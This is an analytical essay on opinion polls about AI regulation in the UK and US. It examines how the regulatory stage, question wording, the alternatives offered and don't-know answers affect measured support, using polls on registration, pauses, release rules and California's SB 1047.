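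The 85% figure is weak evidence about which stage people want regulated, because "stronger laws" could cover both a training run and a hospital's diagnostic software. The survey also asked about six policy trade-offs, on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital ID and access to health service data. None of these is a choice between regulating how companies build a model and regulating its release. Copyright probably comes closest, since it affects what companies may use as training data.

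*What the UK public thinks about AI* presents its 85% as the latest point in a rising trend, after 62% in 2023 and 72% in 2024–25 in surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The rise from 62% to 72% comes from a single series of surveys, so it deserves some weight. The rise to 85% is much weaker evidence of a trend, because the Compass made people choose between laws and voluntary guidelines, and few people would trust the companies to regulate themselves.

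British support for caution is also limited when caution could mean falling behind other countries. Public First asked respondents to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. Dupont and colleagues report that 43% chose responsible development and 39% chose the frontier.

### At release

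Verasight, an American survey firm, asked 1,690 respondents about three release-stage rules on 18 and 19 June 2026 and published the full questionnaire in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It asked whether companies should have to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems, whether they should have to get those systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and whether the federal government should have authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk".

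Disclosure and independent review each had 89% support and about 11% opposition. The power to block had 81% support, or 80% in Verasight's July 2026 summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. Strong support also fell, from 53% for review to 45% for blocking. Since all three questions had the same answer scale and the same respondents, the drop of eight or nine points in overall support is a fairly clean measure of how much less popular a stricter rule is at the same stage.

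Verasight's wording made even the power to block conditional on a finding of risk, which is milder than an unconditional power. It left open who would make the finding and how serious the risk would have to be. Almost any AI system poses some risk, so one respondent might have pictured officials stopping a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, while another pictured them delaying a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

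Verasight also reported no "don't know" answers to these three questions. Many people said they were unsure when other questions in the same survey gave them that option. Asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A good part of the 89% would therefore probably have chosen "not sure" if Verasight had offered it.

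In a breakdown from Verasight, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the power to block a release. The parties differed more on the AP-NORC question about speed, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. People may simply be taking cues from their leaders, which is a simpler explanation than Republicans accepting rules at release but resisting rules on development. President Trump opposed slowing down in September, but in June his administration was using export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market.

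### Why lining the polls up does not isolate the stage

Set out by stage, the main results look like this:

| Stage | Rule or position | Pollster and date | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ban new AI research now | Dupont and colleagues, UK, 2024 | 17% | 40% |
| Before training | Track data centres and chips now | Dupont and colleagues, UK, 2024 | 63% | – |
| Training | Register large training runs | ControlAI, UK, October 2023 | 74% | 8% |
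| Training | Strengthen testing and monitoring of large runs | AI Policy Institute, US, 2023 | 71% | 10% |
| All development | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 30% | 66% chose another pace |
| Release | Independent review before deployment | Verasight, US, June 2026 | 89% | 11% |
| Release | Power to block a system found to pose a risk | Verasight, US, June 2026 | 81% | 19% |

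The 15-point gap between support for registration (74%) and for independent review at release (89%) almost disappears when both figures exclude people who gave no opinion. Of those who took a side on registration, 90% were in favour (74 ÷ 82). The same calculation gives 89% for regulating the creation of models and 88% for AIPI's question on training runs. This isn't a proper correction, because it assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else, and there is no good reason to think so. But it shows that different answer options can produce a gap as big as the apparent difference in support between training-stage and release-stage rules.

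The countries and populations differ too. AIPI surveyed American registered voters, ControlAI surveyed UK adults, and Verasight surveyed US adults. Nearly three years separate the training polls from the release polls, and in that time AI became much more capable and many more people used it. Verasight polled before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, and Quinnipiac after it. The most serious difficulty is that the rules themselves differ. A power to block is much stricter than registration, and Verasight's version also mentions risk. If it gets more support, the reason could be either the later stage or the language about risk.

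Comparisons within a single poll are better because they at least keep the date and the respondents the same. Three are useful, and none shows a large gap in support between mild rules at different stages. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, support was four points higher for registration than for a power over release. In Public First's poll, support was five points lower for tracking chips than for disclosure of training data and safety testing. The University of Maryland's CISSM found 78% support for government audits of AI programs already in use and 74% for making companies disclose training information to the government. The earlier rule was ahead in one poll and behind in two. If people strongly objected to regulating development, support for the earlier rule should have been lower more consistently.

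By comparison, a rule's strictness has a large effect on support. Support was eight points lower when Verasight asked about a power to block instead of a review, and 46 points lower when Public First asked about banning research instead of tracking chips. The most plausible reading of the polls is that people care a lot about whether a rule would stop AI and little about when it would apply.

### A study that varied the rules but not the stage

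*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) is the largest recent study to separate the effects of individual features of AI policy on public support. It surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,029 in the UK and 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features were mixed at random. Because of the random mixing, if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature itself must appeal to them.

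Each proposal had three features: its purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop it (governments or technology firms), and where it would apply (nationally or internationally). Every respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

None of the three features concerns the stage at which rules would apply. The three settings don't distinguish between stages either, because all of them are places where somebody uses AI. A respondent considering rules for police software has no particular reason to think about the training run that produced it.

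The findings still help show how much the stage might matter. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as either of the others. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. It did not depend on political leaning. Who writes the rules shifted choices by only around three points, though it takes up much political debate. If people mostly judge a rule by whether it would keep them safe, the stage it applies to will probably matter to them only as far as they connect it with safety. Someone who has heard about models escaping during tests has a reason, which most people lacked in 2023, to care about development-stage rules.

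Lundgren and Tallberg could have added a fourth feature stating whether a rule would apply before training or before release, but they stopped at three to keep the comparison manageable for respondents. This feature would have been especially demanding because "training" needs more explanation than "national" or "international". Their conjoint experiment can still detect fairly small preferences without an enormous number of respondents because each person makes several choices. The British sample alone made about 18,000.

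### An experiment on the stage alone

A split-ballot experiment would be simpler. The pollster divides a sample into two halves at random and gives them versions of a question that differ only in the stage:

- Before a company starts training a very powerful AI model, it should have to notify the government.
- Before a company releases a very powerful AI model, it should have to notify the government.

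Both halves of the sample would answer on the same days, after the same news, and choose from the same answers, including "don't know". Random assignment makes the halves alike in party, education, knowledge of AI and everything else, apart from chance differences. Any difference in support larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording.

Both halves of the sample should first read the same short explanation of training and release. If only the training version came with an explanation, the experiment would also measure the effect of the explanation. The question should come before any others about AI, so that mentions of superintelligence or deepfakes don't affect the answers. The pollster should also publish the don't-know answers separately for each version. Asking about an unfamiliar stage could easily make more people unsure without increasing opposition, and a government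 would want to know whether people were opposed or unsure.

Asking everyone both questions, as ControlAI did with registration and release, would need fewer people. But respondents like to be consistent, and someone who has just agreed to notification before training will find it awkward to refuse it before release, so their second answer is not independent of their first.

Even when a survey sample is split perfectly, respondents may interpret the same question differently. A person who reads about a rule requiring notice before training may assume that the government will also check the model at release, and see the early rule as extra protection. Another may assume that the early rule replaces the later one. A follow-up question about which stages the law should cover would help distinguish these interpretations.

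The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the pollster wants to detect. Suppose that true support is 74% for one version and 71% for the other, a gap as small as the one between registration and model creation in the October 2023 poll. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. This second figure is the "power" of the experiment. The number of respondents for each wording is then:

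(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.71 × 0.29) ÷ (0.74 − 0.71)² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary from person to person within each half. The last term affects the sample size most, because the gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Comparing two wordings takes about 7,000 respondents, more than three times as many as YouGov surveyed for ControlAI in 2023.

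That is also an underestimate, because pollsters weight their samples. If too few young men answer, the pollster counts each of them as more than one person, and the results become less precise than the number of interviews suggests. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for it. Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey, and AIPI's margin of error in 2023 implies nearly the same figure. With that allowance, the requirement rises to about 5,800 people per wording:

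| Support for the two versions | People per wording, unweighted sample | People per wording, design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% and 71% | 3,500 | 5,800 |
| 74% and 69% | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 74% and 64% | 330 | 550 |

According to the table, an ordinary national poll of 1,100 people could probably detect a ten-point difference, which would be large enough to matter to a legislator. A three-point difference would be expensive to detect and would hardly matter. A pollster could therefore check quite cheaply whether the public has any serious objection to acting before release.

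Finding out whether the stage matters more for strict rules than for mild ones would take a much larger sample. The pollster would need four versions of the question, one about notification and one about permission at each stage. Splitting 7,000 people randomly and equally among the four versions would be enough to measure a three-point effect of the stage, averaged across the two kinds of rule. Detecting a three-point difference between the stage's effect on support for notification and its effect on support for permission would take about four times as many people, or 28,000 before any allowance for weighting.

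None of the results above comes from an experiment that varied only the stage, though the academic literature may contain one. Pollsters could run one as a split-ballot test, which Verasight used in June 2026 for a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% among the 841 people told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69% among the 849 told that "a Senator" had. With groups of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4.5 points before weighting and slightly more than five after it, so the survey was too small to establish whether even Sanders's name affected support.

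## How wording and the alternatives on offer change the answer

Verasight's experiment changed only the name of a proposal's sponsor. Wording usually differs much more between AI polls, and the results can differ with it. In August 2024, two surveys of Californians within ten days of each other put support for the same AI bill at 65% and 28%. No pollster seems to have tested several wordings of the registration question on the same public. The best clues to whether its 74% result would hold under other wordings therefore come from polls on related proposals: bans, pauses, safety tests, and the California bill, which would have put duties on developers before training began.

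### The alternative on offer

In June 2026 AIPI offered 1,007 likely voters three approaches to regulating AI, two at a time. Under "no regulation", only users would answer for illegal uses of a model. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Under the ban, it would be illegal to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had proved that they would be safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

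| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

The ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails. The ban's description was almost word for word the same both times, so the change in the alternative must account for nearly all of the 42-point difference.

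These answers can be consistent, because someone who likes guardrails best, the ban second and no regulation least will pick the ban over no regulation and guardrails over the ban. At least 44% of the sample picked guardrails in both pairings that offered them (78 + 66 − 100). Of the 63% who picked the ban over no regulation, at least two thirds did not pick it over guardrails (42 ÷ 63). The AI Policy Institute likewise concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry, not asking for prohibition.

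The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also tested how the alternative on offer affects support for a local ban on new data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep new data centres out of their community and 21% preferred to let them in. When the alternative came with guardrails, 38% preferred to keep them out and 47% preferred to let them in. AIPI says it described the ban identically in both pairings.

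That drop of 19 points is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful systems. The guardrails probably didn't address what many people dislike about data centres. AIPI's list of possible guardrails included safety and security requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, but did not mention electricity bills, water or noise.

The AI Policy Institute misreads one of its own results when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Both options in that question allowed the data centre, so nobody could refuse it. When people could refuse, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and Republicans accepted the data centre by 54% to 29%. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but it is easy to report the result as approval of the preferred option.

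In January 2025, an earlier version of the survey (AIPI, 2025) asked 1,228 people to choose between a ban, no regulation and "safety mandates", again in pairs. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, and mandates to the ban by 58% to 20%. AIPI conducted the poll for Transformer, whose article *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that without safeguards the public "would rather halt AI development entirely than allow it to proceed unchecked". But 48% is not a majority, and the ban would have stopped only new systems that surpassed existing ones.

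AIPI changed the wording of the ban between the two surveys. In 2025 the ban applied to systems "larger than those currently in existence", and in 2026 to "more powerful" ones. Support for the ban over no regulation rose from 48% to 63%, while the share who were unsure fell from 34% to 19%. The more alarming wording may explain some of the rise, but so may the seventeen months of AI news between the surveys and the change to a narrower sample of likely voters.

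If the word had made the ban much more attractive, support for the ban should also have risen when the alternative was safeguards, but it only went from 20% to 21%. This isn't a clean test, because AIPI also rewrote the safeguards. The 2025 version let a company release a model only after a government board had certified it. The 2026 version dropped the board, which may have won over people who dislike officials approving products.

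### When both options are extreme

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, offered people a choice between a ban and no regulation, similar to AIPI's. It found 34% for unregulated AI, 30% for a ban on AI research and 36% unsure. Its ban trailed by four points, whereas AIPI's led by 46 in June 2026.

A ban on research is much more drastic than the ban AIPI described. AIPI's ban left every existing system alone, so respondents could choose it and keep using the chatbots they had. AIPI told them it would last only "for the time being", until researchers proved that more powerful systems were safe. A ban on research has no such end point and, taken literally, would also stop work on making AI safer. In 2024, 17% of the British public wanted an immediate ban on research, which suggests that few people like the idea in any setting.

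AIPI's description of no regulation may also have raised support for its ban. Respondents read that producers "would not face additional regulation" and that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. They did not read that this approach might bring new medicines sooner or keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, as its defenders would argue.

Without a split-ballot test, we can only guess how much each of these differences contributed to the 50-point swing. But the swing is large enough to rule out a general claim that Americans would rather ban AI than leave it unregulated. Many prefer a temporary ban that states how it would end, an option that AIPI offered but few legislators have proposed in that form.

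### Counterarguments and statements to agree with

For single proposals, AIPI used two formats in June 2026. It presented eight proposals with a short case from supporters and another from critics, and asked whether people supported or opposed them. It presented three others as bare statements, and asked whether people agreed or disagreed. The gap between the formats is wide:

| Proposal | Format | In favour | Against |
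|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Both sides' arguments | 55% | 26% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Both sides' arguments | 59% | 23% |
| Formal safety review before release | Both sides' arguments | 65% | 19% |
| Compulsory safety tests by companies before release | Both sides' arguments | 71% | 13% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
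| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Agree or disagree | 84% | 7% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |

Survey researchers distrust the agree-or-disagree format because of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree to be polite or to finish the questionnaire quickly. All three of AIPI's statements favoured caution, so anyone who agreed by habit increased the measured support for caution. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. AIPI did not publish such a check.

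Acquiescence is unlikely to account for much of the gap, however. Suppose that some share of the sample agrees with anything, and everyone else answers sincerely. Then:

sincere support = (observed agreement − share who agree with anything) ÷ (1 − share who agree with anything)

If one respondent in ten agrees with any statement, excluding them lowers agreement with the statement on smarter-than-human AI from 82% to (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 80%. If one in five does, it falls to about 78%. Nearly half the sample would have to be agreeing automatically for it to fall to the 65% for formal safety review. That is hard to believe, because respondents also answered "not sure" to other questions and chose different options in the forced choices.

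A statement can also carry a premise. AIPI's item on losing control combines the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with the proposal that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it, and respondents give one answer to both. Somebody who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, and probably agrees. Accepting the premise also makes it hard to say that Congress should ignore the risk. The 84% is therefore poor evidence of how many people believe the risk is serious. It isn't evidence of support for any particular law either, because AIPI didn't specify what Congress would do.

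The proposals also differ in substance, so the off switch would very likely have been more popular even if both questions had used the same format. An off switch has no obvious downside for the public, and AIPI did not say who would control it or what would trigger its use. Government testing involves officials, and AIPI's question about it included a warning about slowing down American companies.

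The statement about smarter-than-human AI is the most useful of the three because it is close to another proposal in the same survey, AIPI's ban. The statement says companies should not build such AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them", while the ban would stop them from building more powerful AI until research proved it safe. The same people gave the statement 82% support and the ban either 63% or 21%. Some of the gap reflects real differences, since "should not build" is softer than "illegal", and AI can become more powerful without outsmarting people. But a campaigner who wanted to show public support for restricting development could choose any of three accurate numbers.

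The January 2025 survey allows a fairly clean comparison of answers with and without a counterargument. AIPI first asked about compulsory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI, giving only the reason for them, to prevent theft by foreign adversaries. Support was 68%, with 9% opposed. In the next question, AIPI added the opponents' case, that such rules are burdensome and deter innovation, and asked which side people agreed with more. Sixty-four percent chose the supporters' side and 15% chose the opponents'.

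The counterargument lowered support by four points and raised opposition by six. It might have had a larger effect on people who had not just stated a position. Other surveys also suggest that the public takes arguments about innovation seriously but is not persuaded by them. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), on a poll by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, describes people who want stronger oversight but are conflicted about how far it should go.

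### The pause polls of 2023

In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. Pollsters asked about this development-stage proposal in enough ways to separate some of the effects of wording from other differences between surveys.

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It did not mention anyone who disagreed. Sixty-nine percent of respondents supported a pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

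YouGov then ran a split-ballot experiment with three versions of the question. Support for a pause was 58% in the group that got only the bare question, and 60% in the group that also read about the letter from a thousand technology leaders and the opposition to it. A third group read about the letter but not the opposition. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives the range across the three versions as 58% to 61%, which implies 61% support in the third group. Mentioning the letter therefore raised support by about three points, and adding the opposition lowered it by about one.

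These effects are surprisingly small, and smaller than the eight-point gap between that 61% and the 69% from 3 April, although both groups had read an endorsement from the letter's signatories. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as the date, how respondents were recruited or the rest of the questionnaire.

Rethink Priorities ran its own poll of 2,444 American adults later in April, with wording meant to be more neutral. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed, instead of more than a thousand, and briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

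Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. The wording probably explains only part of the difference, because YouGov still found 60% support in a version that mentioned the opposition. The neutral answer option may matter as much, since a fifth of Rethink Priorities' sample chose it and some of them might have chosen "somewhat support" on a scale without a midpoint. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll (51 ÷ 76) and 74% in YouGov's version with both sides (60 ÷ 81), so the answer options do not explain the whole difference either. Rethink Priorities also drew its respondents from a different online pool and used a statistical model to adjust the results.

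Polls that ask nearly the same question can get very different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question that April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. A 15-point difference between two polls is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect unless the pollster assigned the wordings at random.

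How a pollster describes AI may affect answers more than how it describes the rule. Monmouth found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities points out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could make people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more options between good and harm than Monmouth did, so people who were slightly optimistic could say so instead of choosing the middle option.

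Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause in July and August 2025, while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Respondents were judging a pause by itself. More than a year later, Quinnipiac let respondents choose a slowdown instead, and only 30% wanted a stop.

### One bill, several descriptions

The polls on California's SB 1047 come closest to testing how wording changes the answer, because organisations on both sides paid for them within a few months of each other. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required a developer, "before beginning to initially train a covered model", to be able to shut the model down fully and to have a written safety protocol. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations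 and more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July. It described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken precautions. It then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' complaints about "fear mongering", red tape and companies leaving the state. Support was 59% and opposition 20%. A month later, AIPI's *Poll* reported 65% support and 25% opposition.

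Adam Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, asked 1,005 likely voters about SB 1047 from 9 to 12 August. The poll became known as that of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Rosenblatt (2024) published the full question in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The firm told respondents that a new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected such rules to drive investment and jobs out of California. It gave them no reasons for the bill. Given this description, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

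A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased", and that seems right. AIPI had also mentioned the danger to small developers, but as a worry of the bill's opponents. Bold Decision stated it as fact, which was misleading because a company that spends more than $100 million on training a single model is not a small startup in the ordinary sense. In the previous question, Bold Decision had also primed people to think about money by telling them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The 46% opposition looks low for such hostile wording, since more than half the sample supported the bill or stayed neutral after hearing nothing in its favour.

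Supporters also had one-sided polls. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports a survey paid for by Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill. Respondents learned that companies would have to test powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if those systems could, for example, shut down the power grid. The description did not mention any costs or critics. Economic Security Project Action also cites a David Binder Research poll that found 77% support among California voters.

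For a fairer test, AIPI agreed on the wording of a survey with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. It polled 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September. The question listed the bill's requirements, including safety protocols and audits, and mentioned a new state board. The argument against the bill was that it could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, models that anyone can download and adapt. The argument for it was again about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

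| Poll, 2024 | Who shaped the question | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | A group that favours regulation | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | A group that favours regulation | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Opponents of the bill | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (US voters) | A co-sponsor of the bill | 80% wanted it signed | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

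The jointly written question is the best guide to opinion on SB 1047, and its result is within a few points of AIPI's own polls. This is a good sign for AIPI, because giving a sceptic a say in the wording did not change the result much. The one-sided descriptions produced results about 18 points above the joint result for the bill's supporters and 34 points below it for its opponents. Criticism of an unfamiliar bill may be more persuasive than praise, or Bold Decision may have been less restrained.

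Support slipped in later questions of the joint survey, which gave more space to the critics. When voters considered a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they also learned who stood on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Most of that fall was among Democrats. On the opening question, 68% of them supported the bill, but only 50% sided with its supporters after learning that Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, were against it and Elon Musk was for it. Republicans went from 53% to 47%. The gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to three, which suggests that many people had no firm view of the bill and followed politicians they knew.

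Even the verb in a question affects the answer, and people seem more willing to support a bill than to tell a politician to enact it. In July, AIPI found that 59% supported SB 1047, but only 52% said that Newsom should sign it, and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition also fell, while the share who were not sure rose from 22% to as much as 38%.

None of these polls is much help in judging whether people want rules that apply before training. AIPI's July question described safety tests by companies that develop advanced AI, without saying when they would happen, and the YouGov question placed them before release. The joint question mentioned requirements for developers of large models. Only Bold Decision's question emphasized control over development, but it was too slanted for its result to be useful here. The polls gave respondents almost no indication that the bill's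 duties started before the first training run, which was its most unusual feature.

Two of AIPI's narrower questions come closer. In July it asked, without presenting any arguments, about requiring cloud computing companies to track who builds AI models and to assess the risks. This is similar to registration, except that the cloud company does the reporting. 59% supported it, 11% opposed it and 31% were not sure. Support for the other provisions ranged from 53% for a new state oversight office to 74% for safety measures against hazardous capabilities, so tracking was among the less popular ones, mainly because more people were unsure. In August, AIPI asked whether the law should enforce safety standards before any harm occurs or only hold companies liable after a catastrophe, and respondents preferred enforcing standards before harm by 69% to 17%. Such standards could apply throughout development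 or only just before release.

### Does support survive every framing?

The AI Policy Institute says that support for federal oversight of AI held up across eight framings in its June 2026 survey. Support was lowest, at 59%, for national security testing, and highest, at 78%, when the choice was between guardrails and no regulation. Oversight led by at least five to two in every framing.

The numbers are right, but calling the questions "framings" is a stretch. A framing experiment keeps the proposal fixed and changes the words around it. AIPI also changed the proposal, from testing to formal review to government-led standards, so the eight results show support for several related policies. It also asked six of the eight questions in a row, which encourages consistent answers. The methodology note mentions split-sample experiments, but the published results show a smaller sample only for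 two questions, about past vote and party leaning. If random parts of the sample did see different wordings, the results do not identify them.

The full text of the AI Policy Institute's guardrails questions contains no argument against guardrails and nothing about cost, delay or China, although AIPI writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The 78% comes from one of these guardrails questions. Where AIPI did include the opposing case, support ranged from 59% to 71%. The low end falls to 55% if international standards count as oversight.

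AIPI wrote and reviewed its questions internally, so its range covers only wordings it thought reasonable. Bold Decision's 28% is well outside that range. A politician defending a registration rule would face descriptions more like Bold Decision's than AIPI's, because campaign opponents have no duty to be balanced.

Despite these objections, the evidence supports a narrower version of AIPI's claim. When people hear a fair account of both sides, a majority usually favours compulsory safety rules for advanced AI, though it is closer to 60% than to 80%. Dean Ball had good reason to resist a slanted question, and the wording he accepted produced 62% support. CISSM's respondents found the innovation argument appealing but still backed regulation, and support for a pause differed by only three points between the versions of YouGov's split ballot. Hearing only a bill's drawbacks can eliminate majority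 support, at least when people know little about the bill.

### The words "register", "large" and "training run"

Nobody seems to have tested the wording of the British registration question, so its effects can only be inferred from these other polls. The inference is loose because ControlAI's paraphrase leaves the original text uncertain and British respondents may react differently from Americans.

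The word "register" probably raises support, because it sounds like paperwork. It leaves out the office that would keep the register and the fines for ignoring it, both of which Bold Decision described to Californians. ControlAI also reports the 74% as agreement. If YouGov asked people to agree or disagree, and one in ten agreed with anything, sincere support would be about 71%. If a counterargument then had the same effect as it did on AIPI's cybersecurity question, support would fall by about four more points. A majority would remain after both adjustments, though a one-sided campaign might change that.

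The word "large" could raise or lower support. It reassures people that the rule is aimed at big companies and not at students or small firms, and the SB 1047 polls suggest that this reassurance increases support. But if AIPI's switch from "larger" to "more powerful" had any effect on support for its ban, "large" draws less support than "powerful".

"Training run" is the least vivid of the three. It names a technical process without saying what comes out of it, so respondents have to supply the stakes themselves, from the rest of the questionnaire or from films. A pollster could describe nearly the same duty in two ways, both defensible:

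- Companies should have to tell the government before they start building an AI more powerful than any that exists today.
- Technology companies should have to file a notice with a government office each time they plan a very large computing job.

A survey question that describes a training run as building a more powerful AI would very likely get more support than one that describes it as a computing job, perhaps by ten points or more, though neither description would be false.

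The alternative on offer might matter more than any of these words. YouGov's respondents seem to have judged registration by itself, or in effect against doing nothing. Registration could easily lose to compulsory safety testing by a wide margin, as AIPI's ban lost to guardrails, even if hardly anyone objected to a register. If the alternative were a licence to train, registration might lose people who want something stronger and gain people who distrust officials. A government can both keep a register and test models, so a poll that made people choose between the two would measure priorities, and a low score for registration would not mean that the public opposed it.

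## What a don't-know answer tells us

Only 18% of YouGov's British respondents chose "don't know" on registration, and 20% on model creation. ControlAI infers that the rest had real views. That follows only if people without an opinion usually admit it. Survey researchers have tested whether they do for decades, sometimes by asking about laws that do not exist. The answer depends heavily on how much the question's wording seems to explain the topic.

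### Who took no side in October 2023

If technical language discouraged people from giving an opinion, the technical questions should have drawn more don't-knows than the plain ones. ControlAI published both support and opposition for six items, so subtracting both from 100% gives the share who took no side. ControlAI labels this share "don't know" for the registration and model creation items. For the other four, it may include people who picked a neutral answer.

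| Proposal | Took no side | Support if all of them were opposed | Support with them left out | Support if all of them agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 9% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Set up a global watchdog | 14% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Register large training runs | 18% | 74% | 90% | 92% |
| Slow the growth of AI capabilities | 19% | 57% | 70% | 76% |
| Regulate the creation of models | 20% | 71% | 89% | 91% |
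| Limit models nobody understands | 20% | 69% | 86% | 89% |

Judging by how many took no side, people found it no harder to take a position on registering training runs than on slowing AI down. Anyone can understand the idea of slowing AI down, yet 19% were undecided about it. Twice as many people took no side on registration as on deepfakes, which fits the idea that the technical questions were harder, but the result on slowing AI down does not.

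People who answered "don't know" about a slowdown may have had different reasons from those who did so about a register. Someone can understand a slowdown and still be torn, because it might prevent accidents but also delay useful products. A register gives the public little reason to feel torn, so the 18% who answered "don't know" about it probably included more people who did not follow the question. ControlAI's figures do not separate these people from those who understood the question but were undecided.

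### What the undecided could change

The last three columns of the table show how much depends on the people who took no side. If YouGov had somehow got an answer from all of them, support for registration would have been:

74 + 18 × (share of the undecided who agree)

Support would be 74% if none of the undecided respondents agreed, 83% if half did, and 92% if all did. Leaving them out gives 90% (74 ÷ 82), which is right only if nine in ten of them would have agreed. That share seems too high, since people who hesitate over a proposal are probably less keen on it than people who don't.

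How we count don't-know answers hardly matters for registration, because the whole range from 74% to 92% is a large majority. It matters a lot for some other questions. In January 2025 AIPI asked Americans about a new foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that then housed the US AI Safety Institute. Support was 43%, opposition was 18%, and 39% were not sure. If we leave out the people who were unsure, support is 70%, the same as for slowing AI in the British poll. But support for the foundation could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so it might not have a majority, while support for slowing AI could not fall below 57%.

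The undecided therefore could not have overturned the majority for registration that ControlAI reports, whatever they thought. But the bounds are calculated as if every "agree" and "disagree" were a real opinion, so they don't account for respondents who had no opinion and answered anyway.

### Answers from people with no opinion

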